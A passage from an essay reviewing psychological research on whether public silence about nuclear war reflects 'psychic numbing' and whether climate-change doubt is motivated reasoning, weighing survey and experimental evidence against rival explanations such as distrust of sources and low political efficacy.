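Some critics disliked even the way Lifton wrote about the survivors. A reviewer of *Death in Life* in The New York Review of Books complained that he portrayed them as neurotics, and so belittled what they had learned from the bomb and anything they did as a result.

### Despair work and the psychiatrists

Joanna Macy, an American teacher and environmental activist who died in 2025, developed a practice based on the idea of numbing. In *Greatest Danger*, published in Tricycle, she argues that social taboos keep people from expressing despair about the world, and that suppressing this despair numbs them. She considers the numbness more dangerous than war or climate change, because it makes people less able to take in information and respond to it.

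Macy's remedy was to bring people together in workshops to talk about their fear and grief. *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (Macy, 1983) is a handbook for leading these workshops, which she called Despair and Empowerment Work at the time. According to Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025), she believed that people needed permission to feel what they already felt, with other people and without anyone telling them to stay cheerful.

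A task force of the American Psychiatric Association also took up the subject in *Psychosocial Aspects of Nuclear Developments* (1981), a report of seven articles on emotional responses to nuclear weapons and nuclear power, the effects of secrecy, relations with the Soviet Union, and the impact on children and adolescents. Around the same time, researchers questioned about 1,100 young Americans and found that many were concerned about nuclear war. The report gave the subject professional standing, but a professional body's interest in how the threat affected people does not show that most of them were numb to it.

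Lifton and Macy's account predicts that people will know about the danger but report little feeling about it, and that those who seem calm will have fears that come out in other ways, such as nightmares. It also predicts that people will act once they have faced those fears, and that numbness will deepen as the threat grows. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Joanna Macy and the Psychology of Looking Away* (2025) describes Macy seeing this last pattern in the Cold War, when people became quieter and more distant as the danger increased.

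### What people told pollsters

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly American surveys, going back to 1945. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about a quarter of people thought nuclear war within ten years was very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. When asked about the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes, people in Pittsburgh gave an average estimate of one in three, and people in Chicago one in two.

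The share of people who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. Fiske pointed out that someone who sees a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, and feels almost certain to die in it, is in effect reporting about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. That is more than three times the risk that Isidor Rabi had refused to call remote when he argued with Enrico Fermi. Yet most people said they seldom thought or worried about nuclear war.

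Respondents did report fear, terror and sadness when researchers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind. But how worried people appear depends partly on how the question is worded, a problem that *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) addresses. An open question, such as what the country's most urgent problem is, shows what people already have on their minds, while a question that names nuclear war shows what they feel once someone has raised the subject. The same person can truthfully give a calm answer to the first and a frightened answer to the second.

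About 77% of people told pollsters they supported a mutual freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear weapons. But most people did nothing else about the danger, such as write to their representatives, sign petitions, or join or donate to campaigning groups.

The evidence that best fits numbing is how people pictured a nuclear war. When Americans were asked to describe one, they talked more about ruined buildings than about dead and injured people, and they used general phrases such as "utter destruction" about twice as often as concrete details. Survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. The Americans may have kept their images vague to protect themselves, but they may also have been vague because, unlike the survivors, they had never experienced a nuclear attack and were often describing it to a stranger on the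 telephone.

### When the public was not silent

The rise and fall of public concern is harder to explain as numbing. Boyer describes the 1950s and early 1960s as years of intense fear, when people worried about radioactive fallout in their milk and went to films about giant ants from a nuclear test site. Campaigners against nuclear testing founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in 1957, and thousands attended its rally at Madison Square Garden in 1960. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem.

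Then in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. By 1965 only 16% of Americans named war as the most urgent problem. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

If people went numb because the threat was unbearable, they should have been at least as numb in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, as in 1965. Boyer praised Lifton's insights but objected that a permanent tendency to numbness could not explain these cycles. He suggested several causes that did change at the right time:

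- The test ban and later treaties made war seem less likely.
- Testing moved underground, so people no longer saw or read about explosions.
- Officials promised cheap electricity and medical advances from the "peaceful atom", which gave people a happier picture of nuclear technology.
- Nuclear strategy became a technical subject for a small group of experts.

Some of this relief was mistaken. The United States tested more nuclear weapons in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both sides kept improving their weapons. But the risk of nuclear war depends on how likely countries are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have. Boyer accepted that the thaw in relations gave people some rational grounds to be less afraid.

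Polls on the likelihood of war support the same conclusion. Pollsters asked Americans this question some 200 times from 1944 onwards, according to *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*. Americans expected war more during crises than in quiet periods. This is what we would expect if people were following the news rather than becoming more numb as the danger grew.

Lifton could reply that numbness sometimes breaks down. In his 1982 article *Beyond psychic numbing*, he saw hope in the growing public awareness behind the new movement against nuclear weapons. That is consistent with his theory, but unless the theory predicts when numbness will begin and end, it fits an apathetic decade as well as an anxious one.

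### Other reasons to stay silent

People who expect a terrible war may do nothing about it because they think nothing they do will help. Psychologists use the term "political efficacy" for the belief that one's actions can influence politics. In Fiske's review, this belief was one of the clearest differences between campaigners against nuclear weapons and everyone else. Unlike most other people, campaigners thought that citizens working together could prevent a nuclear war.

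An invented example shows how far this can justify inaction. Suppose a campaign of one million people would reduce the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point, and that each member contributes equally:

effect of one member = 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

A woman who cares only about her own safety gains almost nothing by joining the campaign, so she can stay at home without deceiving herself. But if the war would kill 200 million people, her share of the campaign saves two lives on average. If she cares about strangers and accepts these figures, she has a good reason to join. The small effect of her action therefore excuses staying at home only if she thinks the campaign would probably fail or that her own part would make no difference. Fiske noted that nobody really knew whether citizens' action would help to prevent nuclear war and that informed people disagreed.

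People also had jobs, children and bills to think about. Fiske pointed out that most people pay little attention to politics and almost never do anything political beyond voting, if that. Their inaction on nuclear war needs a special explanation only if they did less about it than about other issues they thought important, so a good test of numbing would have compared the two.

Others may have stayed silent because they trusted deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The rival explanations differ in what they imply would change people's behaviour:

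| Explanation | Why people do nothing | What should lead them to act |
|---|---|---|
| Psychic numbing | The danger is too painful to feel. | Facing their fear and despair |
| Low political efficacy | They think they cannot affect the outcome. | Evidence that citizens can change policy |
| Competing concerns | They have other things on their minds. | An event that makes them think about war |
| Trust in deterrence | They think the weapons prevent war. | Signs that deterrence is failing |

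*The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, provided a rough test when an American network broadcast it in November 1983. Dozens of researchers studied its effects. Viewers thought about nuclear war more, became more pessimistic about surviving one, and said they were less likely to put the threat out of their minds. Some felt more worried or hopeless. People who had not seen the film changed too, probably because of its huge publicity. But after several weeks, people were thinking about the subject less again.

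The film had no measurable effect on people's views about arms control or defence spending, or on their sense that they could influence either. It did not produce a flood of letters to the White House or Congress, and though some people contacted campaigning groups, they mainly asked for information. Frightening people and making them think about war was not enough to get most of them to act, as one would expect if they still thought they could do nothing. Macy could fairly object that watching a film at home is very different from sharing grief in a workshop.

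Goroff (1988), a supporter of Macy, argued in *Transcending Despair* that people feel powerless because they repress their fear of nuclear disaster. If so, powerlessness is a symptom of numbing rather than a rival explanation for public silence. Surveys that measure numbing and powerlessness at a single point in time cannot show which comes first. A researcher could have randomly assigned volunteers either to one of Macy's workshops or to a class on how earlier campaigns had changed policy, then counted the letters and donations from each group over the next year.

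### Were activists in better mental health?

If suppressing despair harms people, activists who have faced their despair should have better mental health than other people. A critic of the movement might expect them to have worse mental health, because people who are anxious about everything become activists.

The findings in Fiske's review don't clearly support either side. In some studies, activists reported more worry, anxiety and anger than other people but less hopelessness. They also felt more in control of their lives in general and thought their family and friends supported their activism. These are signs of both distress and confidence, and none of them is a diagnosis of good or bad mental health.

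Other surveys, which did not focus on activists, found that people with more nuclear anxiety tended to have lower self-esteem, use drugs more and feel they lacked support. Fiske warned that fear of nuclear war might make people vulnerable, or that people who were already vulnerable might focus their fears on nuclear war.

Survivalists are evidence that people could be calm about nuclear war without avoiding the thought of it. They built shelters, stored food and planned how their families would escape. They thought that nuclear war was fairly likely and that nobody could prevent it, but they did not report being worried, apparently because they expected to survive. They may have been badly mistaken about their chances, but they had clearly not put nuclear war out of their minds, since they were preparing for it.

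### What result would have counted against denial?

In the 1980s, one group of psychologists ran three studies to test whether denial was people's main response to the threat of nuclear war. They concluded that it was, based on participants' reports of overwhelming fear and sadness. To overcome the paralysis they thought denial caused, they recommended that people immerse themselves in these feelings and become actively involved. They also recommended messages that were only moderately frightening.

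This is an odd inference, because people who say they are overwhelmed by fear are not obviously hiding it. Other writers cited people's lack of reported worry as evidence of numbing. If reports of fear and reports of calm both support the theory, no survey of feelings can count against it.

A report of fear should count as evidence against numbing. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of being numb, and that 30% of numb people would say they were very afraid, compared with 80% of everyone else. If the person reports great fear, the probability that they are numb falls to about 27%. These figures are invented, but the probability will fall whenever numb people are less likely than others to report fear, as they should be if numbness means a loss of feeling.

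A better defense of the psychologists' conclusion is that people may push the threat out of their minds from day to day and feel the fear only when a researcher makes them dwell on it. But that difference would not be enough to show denial, because many dangers produce it. Most people would say that the death of their child is a terrifying thought, yet they do not think about it while making breakfast. To show denial, researchers would need signs that people were actively keeping the thought away. They could have tested whether people would pay to avoid learning about nuclear war, as Ganguly and Tasoff later did with tests for herpes.

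Supporters of the theory had some evidence of fear beneath the surface. Boyer mentions scattered reports of nightmares, and when a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. But someone who knows about nuclear missiles might think of them in a sudden blackout without having repressed anything. Some therapists found deep fear of nuclear war in long interviews, but their patients were not typical of the public. Fiske said that the necessary research would combine in-depth interviews with representative samples, and that apparently nobody had done it. If such interviews had found that most people who seemed calm really were calm, that would have counted strongly against Lifton's account.

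Fiske also suggested why concerned researchers might see denial where there was none. People tend to overestimate how many others share their attitudes, which psychologists call the false consensus bias. A psychologist who feels that the threat of nuclear war is urgent may assume that everyone feels the same underneath, and so conclude that anyone who looks calm must have suppressed that feeling.

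### Research since the Cold War

Later research has not filled the gap. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched for studies on the subject and found 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Most appeared either around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Psychologists wrote many of the earlier articles, on subjects such as anxiety and numbing. Political scientists wrote more of the recent ones, often about when people would approve of using nuclear weapons.

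Together the articles report on about 644,000 participants, but only 22% of the articles used samples that represented the general population. Nine articles studied activists. Four of the studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers had publicly recorded their plans in advance. Most participants lived in Western countries, especially the United States. The reviewers found studies of people who had lived near nuclear tests only in Kazakhstan, and none from the Pacific, Algeria, Australia or the American test sites in Nevada and New Mexico.

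Researchers also measured denial in ways that could not separate it from disagreement. One questionnaire that Kause and colleagues describe treated it as denial to be overly optimistic about people's ability to deal with nuclear weapons. Another study measured psychic numbing partly by asking whether people considered nuclear war a critical issue and tried to learn about it. Someone who had thought carefully and decided that arms control would work could score high on the first measure, and someone who was more worried about cancer could score high on the second. Only a question in the second study about whether people blocked their feelings came close to what Lifton meant by psychic numbing.

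Psychologists themselves said little about nuclear war for about two decades. Kause said in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* that she had studied risk for ten years without coming across the nuclear topic in her field. The reviewers suggest ordinary reasons, such as that disarmament after the Cold War made the subject seem less urgent, although a follower of Lifton might call the silence numbing too.

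Public fear of nuclear war returned when the danger increased again. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Abanoub Riad and his colleagues surveyed almost 600 university students in Czechia, and around 40% said that the possibility of nuclear war made them feel depressed and that such a war was very possible in their lifetimes. The survey questioned students only once, so it cannot show how their feelings had changed. Students who followed the news more often were more anxious in general, but anxious people may check the news more. Still, the growing threat does not seem to have made these students numb.

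### Numb to numbers

Many psychologists now use "psychic numbing" to mean something else, a failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) studied it in survey experiments with 2,957 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. They could continue the ground war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war. They told about half of the participants that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and told the rest it would kill 2 million.

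Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk. When the article did not mention military deaths, about 14% of participants supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 15% supported one that would kill 2 million. When 40,000 soldiers would otherwise die, 50% supported the smaller strike and 36% the larger one. The number of civilian deaths had little effect on support until at least 8,000 soldiers were at risk. More than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

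The researchers then let everyone choose between the ground war and the two strikes. Among those who had previously seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, but support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". So people responded to the number of deaths when they could compare two figures, but had trouble judging a large number on its own.

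This does not support Lifton's theory, because it describes a different kind of numbing. Lifton thought that people dulled their feelings because the threat to themselves and their world was unbearable. Slovic and colleagues argue that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, which requires no motive. A campaigner who lies awake worrying about nuclear war may still feel much the same about 100,000 deaths as about 2 million, and a military planner who feels nothing about either may still count the dead correctly.

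Some of the participants' indifference to the death toll may also have come from their principles rather than from numbness. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are always wrong will reject both strikes, and someone who wants to punish Iran as severely as possible may accept both. Participants with punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive views.

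### Was trust in deterrence a judgement?

Strategists could answer the diagnosis of denial by saying that people who relied on deterrence had looked at the danger and judged deterrence the best way to prevent it. On this view, a citizen who was calm because neither side could attack without being destroyed had a reason to be. Boyer traces the idea of deterrence to Bernard Brodie's 1946 book *The Absolute Weapon*, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made it the public basis of policy in the 1960s. Strategists themselves did not always sound reassured. Albert Wohlstetter called his 1959 article on deterrence "The Delicate Balance of Terror".

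The surveys give this reply some support. Most Americans wanted a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one, which makes sense if they disliked the arms race but thought their country needed weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them. Fiske also describes early research that sorted people by their outlook on nuclear war. Those who favoured deterrence reported some worry and thought war moderately likely, while those who trusted human goodness to prevent it reported little anxiety.

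Trust in deterrence cannot explain all of the silence, though. People who saw a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes had little faith that the weapons would prevent it. Boyer thought that the public only vaguely understood what the strategists were debating, so many people may have deferred to experts without judging for themselves. Deferring to experts is often sensible, but ordinary citizens could not easily check whether these experts deserved it, because much of the information was secret.

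The strategists' language could also have made nuclear war easier to ignore, whatever they intended. They discussed it in acronyms, and the armed forces gave missiles friendly or heroic names such as Hound Dog and Minuteman. Abstract language may dull feeling, as Lifton feared, but specialists in many fields use it because it is quick and precise.

A more direct way to challenge the strategists is to ask whether deterrence works. Deterrence depends on leaders weighing the costs of a nuclear attack and deciding against it. Slovic and colleagues found that many people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended on which other options they saw and on how punitive the people themselves were. If presidents and generals decide in the same way, deterrence is less reliable than its supporters think. But the participants were members of the public answering an online survey, so the experiments don't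 show how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

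## Do people reject climate science because they dislike what it implies?

Public silence about nuclear war was hard to explain, partly because nobody knew how likely a war was. Climate change offers a better test because climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activities have caused the recent warming. Most people who hear of their findings therefore have good reason to accept them, but many do not. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which half of American adults said that humans played only a partial role in climate change, or little or none.

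Belief divides sharply along political lines. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* (Jacquet, Dietrich and Jost, 2014) reports a 2010 Gallup survey in which 74% of liberals but only 30% of conservatives agreed that global warming was already having effects. Many doubters know what scientists think. In a 2018 study by Josh Pasek that Bayes and colleagues review, 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves.

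### A divide that grows with knowledge

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea that people underrate climate change because they know too little science or reason poorly about technical matters. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered questions on basic physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 mathematical problems. If the idea were true, people with higher scores should have rated the risk higher.

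People with higher science aptitude worried slightly less about climate change, but the difference was trivial. Less concerned people got an average of 12.6 out of 22 questions right and more concerned people 12.3, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk*.

People's values mattered far more. Kahan and colleagues compared "hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike collective interference in individuals' decisions, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want less inequality and more attention to shared needs. The first group gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15, and the second gave it 7.4. These groups overlap only loosely with the political parties, and the average member of each identified as an independent who leaned towards one party. Yet their ratings differed by more than party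 and ideology would predict even between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

The gap was also wider among people who scored higher on science knowledge and numeracy. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores tended to be more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores tended to be less worried (−0.12). Ratings of the risk from nuclear power diverged in the same way. The correlations for climate change were small, accounting for about 1% of the differences in concern within each group, and values made a much larger difference. The result is therefore weak support for the claim that education makes denial worse, though people often cite it as proof.

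### Fitting in with friends and colleagues

Kahan and colleagues explain the divide by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. Co-workers may shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax may be treated similarly. Neither can affect the climate by changing their mind, so Kahan and colleagues consider it perfectly rational for an individual to side with their peers. If everyone does so, however, the public may take much too long to agree about a danger to everyone. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons".

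In both this account and the economic models of wishful belief, people lose little by being wrong about a danger they cannot prevent. But in this account they gain their friends' approval rather than relief from fear, so the same motive can lead some people to dismiss a danger and others to believe in it. The professor in Boston, for example, could hold a correct belief about the climate because friends approve of it, rather than because of the evidence.

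The refinery worker could also keep his job and his friends by saying nothing, whatever he believed. The danger of being shunned explains what people say around others more easily than what they think. Kahan and colleagues reply that people also want to avoid inner conflict, and that they favour their group's evidence without noticing. This is plausible, but the survey measured everything at once and did not change anyone's motives. People who know more science may simply know more of the arguments that their own trusted sources make. Kahan and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and say it needs experimental tests.

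### Do people use mathematical skill to defend their side?

In 2017 Kahan and three colleagues published an experiment on what they called motivated numeracy, the use of skill with numbers to reach a politically welcome answer. Participants saw a small table of results and had to say what it showed. The results concerned a skin cream in one version and a ban on carrying concealed handguns in another.

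The table was designed to mislead anyone who only glanced at it. Suppose that crime fell in 200 of the 300 cities that banned handguns and in 80 of the 100 cities that did not. A hasty reader sees that 200 is much larger than 80 and concludes that the ban worked. But crime fell in 67% of the cities with a ban and in 80% of those without one, so the cities without a ban did better. (These figures are invented.)

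People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, their skill helped them mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people who could work out the right answer from the table did so only when they disliked the obvious one.

Emil Persson and colleagues tried to repeat this result in 2021 and did not clearly confirm it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The popular claim that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves about politics therefore has weak support. Even the original result need not show bias, because it can be sensible to check an answer more carefully when it contradicts what one already has reason to believe.

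### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem exists because they dislike the solution. Someone who hates taxes might doubt global warming because he expects it to lead to a carbon tax. Surveys cannot show whether this happens. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policies among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But they point out that dislike of the policies could be lowering belief, rather than low belief reducing support for the policies.

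Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in experiments reported in *Solution Aversion*. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century, and then read a proposed solution. When the solution was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans thought that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, such as innovative green technology, 55% did. Democrats gave much the same answers in both cases, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). Solution aversion also affected people on the left. In an experiment about violent burglary, supporters of gun control played down the number of break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

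This is better evidence of motive than a survey, since a tax has no bearing on how fast the planet is warming. But the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If about 45 Republicans read each version, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 52 percentage points. The question was also about whether temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, so a Republican who accepted that humans were heating the planet but expected only two degrees of warming would count as a disbeliever.

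Readers may also have used the proposal to judge the source. A forecast paired with a call for a carbon tax looks like the work of someone who wants the tax, and a reader who distrusts such people could discount the forecast in good faith. To rule this out, the researchers could have told all participants that the forecast came from the same institute and the remedy from a separate body.

A newer study gives reason to doubt that Republicans oppose climate policies mainly because they dislike regulation. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey that asked 1,516 Republicans about cutting emissions and about adapting to extreme weather. They were more favourable to adaptation, and most favourable when the questions did not mention human-caused climate change. Yet the adaptation policies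 included tighter government rules on buildings and compulsory weather insurance for businesses, which people who objected only to government interference should also have disliked.

The preference for adaptation was strongest among committed Republicans, which fits party loyalty better than dislike of regulation. It could also reflect an honest difference of belief, since someone who thinks storms are getting worse for natural reasons should want stronger buildings and see no point in cutting emissions.

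### Defending the existing order

Accepting climate change can mean accepting that one's society has done great harm. System justification is psychologists' term for the wish to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate. In 2010 Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith measured it by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements such as "Most policies serve the greater good". Those who agreed more strongly also showed more denial of environmental problems, as the researchers recount in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*.

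Men and conservatives tended to score higher on system justification than women and liberals, and this explained at least part of the difference in how much each group cared about the environment. Psychologists call this mediation, because gender and political views appear to affect environmental concern at least partly through system justification.

This kind of mediation analysis relies on correlations, so it does not show that a wish to defend society caused the doubts. A woman who thinks American institutions generally work well might infer that they would deal with any serious pollution, without having any motive to defend them. The theory also does not specify which part of the system people will defend. National science academies are established institutions, just as oil companies are, so a strong wish to defend the existing order could make someone trust climate scientists more.

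The theory implies that people have less need to defend an economy that seems secure. PsyPost's *Psychological link found between climate change denial and belief in free market* (2016) describes research in which Americans seemed more willing to accept the evidence for human-caused warming if they believed the economy was strong and stable. But they may also have thought that a rich country could afford to act. These findings, like those from the experiments on just-world beliefs and dire climate messages, fit the proposed motive but don't rule out simpler explanations.

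### Distrust can look like denial

James Druckman, who also worked on the study of adaptation, and Mary McGrath raise the identification problem for this whole body of research. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (2018), they argue that almost all of the evidence also fits people who want to be accurate but trust different sources.

Suppose two sceptics, Tom and Will, read a report from climate scientists and hardly change their minds. Like Ben and Carl in the earlier example, they have different reasons. Tom thinks that climate scientists exaggerate to win funding. Will has nothing against the scientists but cannot bear their conclusion, so he finds fault with the report.

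Showing Will and Tom a second report, in which the same scientists conclude that humans caused none of the warming, might not tell them apart. Will should welcome it, but Tom's distrust of the scientists might not lead him to reject it. People often find a source more believable when it goes against its expected bias, as when a liberal news outlet criticises a Democrat. Tom might reason that scientists who usually exaggerate the human role would hardly deny it without strong evidence. He would then accept the second report as readily as Will does, but for an honest reason.

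Druckman and McGrath go through several well-known findings and show how each could arise in either way:

| Finding | If people are protecting a belief | If people want to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| People who were surer of global warming later used less conservative media. | They looked for agreement. | They chose the outlets they thought reliable. |
| From 2010 to 2014, Democrats came to favour more action on climate change and Republicans less. | Each side resisted unwelcome evidence. | Each side heard different news, or followed its own politicians. |
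| A message about the scientific consensus persuaded everyone except well-informed Republicans. | They discredited the message because it contradicted them. | They had little faith in climate scientists. |
| None of eight messages won Republicans over to government action, and three made them more opposed. | They thought up counterarguments. | They took the message as meant for their opponents and inferred that the opposite was good for them. |

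Of the explanations that assume people reason honestly, the one that says they choose news outlets they think are reliable is easy to believe. The explanation of the backfiring messages is harder to believe, because it requires readers to work out who a message is for and then conclude the opposite. Still, many people do this with advice from a rival.

The former Republican congressman Robert Inglis, whom Van Boven and colleagues quote, recalled dismissing climate change as "hooey" during his first six years in office without looking into the science. He opposed it because Al Gore, a leading Democrat, supported it. This may be motivated reasoning, but Inglis could also have been using Gore as a guide to what was false. That is a careless way to judge a scientific question, but it does not require him to want a particular answer.

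Distrust of climate scientists is common enough that it could explain much of the rejection of climate science. Druckman and McGrath report that fewer than half of Americans have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. When findings have consequences for regulation, people may suspect that scientists want the regulation, and fossil fuel companies and their allies have had good reason to encourage that suspicion.

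The philosopher Karen Kovaka describes another group of sceptics, who say they are on the side of science but reject what they know most climate scientists accept. She suggests that they have mistaken ideas about how scientific inquiry should work, and that these combine with partisan bias. For example, someone who thinks that real science always uses controlled experiments might dismiss climate models as guesswork. Such a person would need a better understanding of scientific methods more than help facing a painful truth.

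Distrust of climate scientists can itself result from motivated reasoning, though. If Tom came to suspect them because he disliked their conclusions, then his dislike influenced him earlier, when he was deciding whom to trust. Druckman and McGrath say only that researchers have seldom identified motivated reasoning, not that it is rare. They also warn against assuming that an honest reasoner will get the right answer. In one experiment, a video promoting a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. In others, people were more inclined to believe in climate change on unusually warm days, so they reached the correct conclusion for a poor reason.

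### Experiments that change people's motives

To show that a wish affects belief, researchers need to change the wish and keep the evidence the same. Toby Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Cook did something close to this in a 2014 study of opinions about an American energy law. All participants read facts about the law. Some also read that Democrats endorsed it, and others that Republicans did. The researchers told some participants they would have to justify their position on the law, told others they would have to justify their loyalty to their party, and told the rest neither.

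When people were not told to justify their position, they supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed the identical law if the other party did. Endorsements had no effect when people were told to justify their position. If people had treated an endorsement simply as useful information, they should have kept using it when they were trying hard to be accurate. So this is fairly good evidence that party loyalty partly explains their answers.

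The study is weaker evidence about climate denial, because participants were judging a policy, not a fact about the climate. They may also have said things they did not believe. Druckman and McGrath point out that people sometimes use a survey question to show support for their party, or answer the question they wish the researcher had asked. For example, a person who ticks "humans are not causing climate change" may mean that they oppose carbon taxes.

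In 2020 Robin Bayes, Druckman and two colleagues tried to give Republicans different motives before they read messages about climate change. The messages did not backfire, which weakens the idea that sceptics cling harder to their beliefs whenever someone contradicts them. In their 2026 review, Bayes and colleagues accept that such backlash is uncommon and that people usually just dismiss unwelcome information. But they still think Republicans oppose cutting emissions partly because they want to keep in line with their party.

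### Would people deny climate change to excuse themselves?

The largest experiment on the subject looked for a different motive. Someone who drives a big car or flies across the Atlantic for holidays could feel better about it by doubting that humans are changing the climate. Stoetzer and Zimmermann tried to create a small version of this situation with 4,000 American adults. A journal approved their plan before they collected any data, so they could not choose their hypotheses to suit the results.

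One group of participants could either let a $20 donation go to an organisation that fights climate change or take the money for themselves. A comparison group could only decide how to divide $20 between two such organisations. Both groups then answered a surprise question about how many climate scientists out of 100 doubted that human activities were the main cause of recent warming. They could earn up to $4 for an accurate answer.

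About 41% of participants who had the chance to take the donation did so. If people excuse selfish behaviour by doubting the science, everyone given the chance should, on average, have believed that more scientists had doubts than the comparison group did. Their average answer was lower, at 33 compared with 36. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 points below the comparison group to 0.8 points above it, so a self-serving shift of more than about one point is unlikely.

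Stoetzer and Zimmermann offered other participants a choice of two short videos, one that followed the science and one that played down climate change. About 50% of those who could take the donation chose the slanted video, compared with 51% of those who could not. Another group knew about the choice of videos before deciding what to do with the money. The slanted video could have given them an excuse to take the money, but they were not significantly more likely to do so.

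The measures seem to have worked. Democrats in the comparison group answered 13 points lower than Republicans, and 60% of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats. So the experiment could detect a real division in belief, and it showed no sign that a selfish act had widened it.

Still, the motive may have been too weak. Only one participant in ten had a chance of extra payment, and the researchers carried out just one of that person's two decisions, so taking the donation was worth $1 on average. People who took it also had easier excuses than denying climate change, such as needing the money or thinking that $20 would not save the planet. The motive may be stronger for someone whose whole career is in coal, because they have much more to excuse.

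Stoetzer and Zimmermann's experiment also measured beliefs about what scientists think, which can differ from beliefs about the climate. Among the strong Republicans Pasek studied, twice as many acknowledged the scientists' view as shared it. The experiment would have missed any participants who accepted that scientists agree but excused themselves by deciding that the scientists were all wrong.

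They offer two explanations for their result. One is that motivated reasoning may play very little part in beliefs about climate change, perhaps because many people feel no guilt about harming the climate and so need no excuse. The other is that loyalty to a group may matter much more than a wish to excuse oneself. IZA, a research institute in Bonn where Stoetzer works, says the study gives some indication that denial is part of certain groups' political identity. Republicans and Democrats in the experiment did hold different beliefs, as they do in ordinary surveys, but the experiment did not test the effect of group loyalty, because the researchers did not change anyone's loyalties.

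The average participant in the comparison group thought that more than a third of climate scientists doubted that humans are causing global warming, when hardly any do. These participants had no chance to take money for themselves in the experiment, so a wish to excuse doing so cannot explain their error. Some may have been misled and others may never have heard the figure, and better information could help both groups.

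### When the weather turns extreme

Those who still favour the motivated account can reply that a null result for one motive does not rule out the others. The 2026 review *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* examines what happens when climate change affects people directly. A flood or hurricane gives people a strong reason to want accurate beliefs. It also provides evidence that does not come from a scientist or politician, so distrust of sources should matter less.

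Living with floods, storms or rising seas does not reliably bring Democrats and Republicans to agree about climate change. In Pittsburgh, Democrats and other residents noticed similar changes in flood risk, but Democrats were more likely to blame climate change. After a hurricane in North Carolina, Republicans in the affected area moved closer to Democrats on average, but the most politically engaged Republicans became more sceptical. On the Gulf Coast, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats about rising seas, even after researchers accounted for how exposed their homes were. Their decisions about owning homes seemed consistent with this optimism, which suggests it was sincere.

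Bayes and colleagues take such findings as signs that partisanship affects how people see the weather. But people can notice a flood without knowing what caused it. A single storm could happen with or without climate change, and people have to rely on scientists to know how much more likely warming made it. Someone who distrusted those scientists before the flood may reasonably distrust them afterwards. This explanation fits the engaged Republicans in North Carolina less well, although they were also the most likely to have followed what conservative commentators said about the hurricane.

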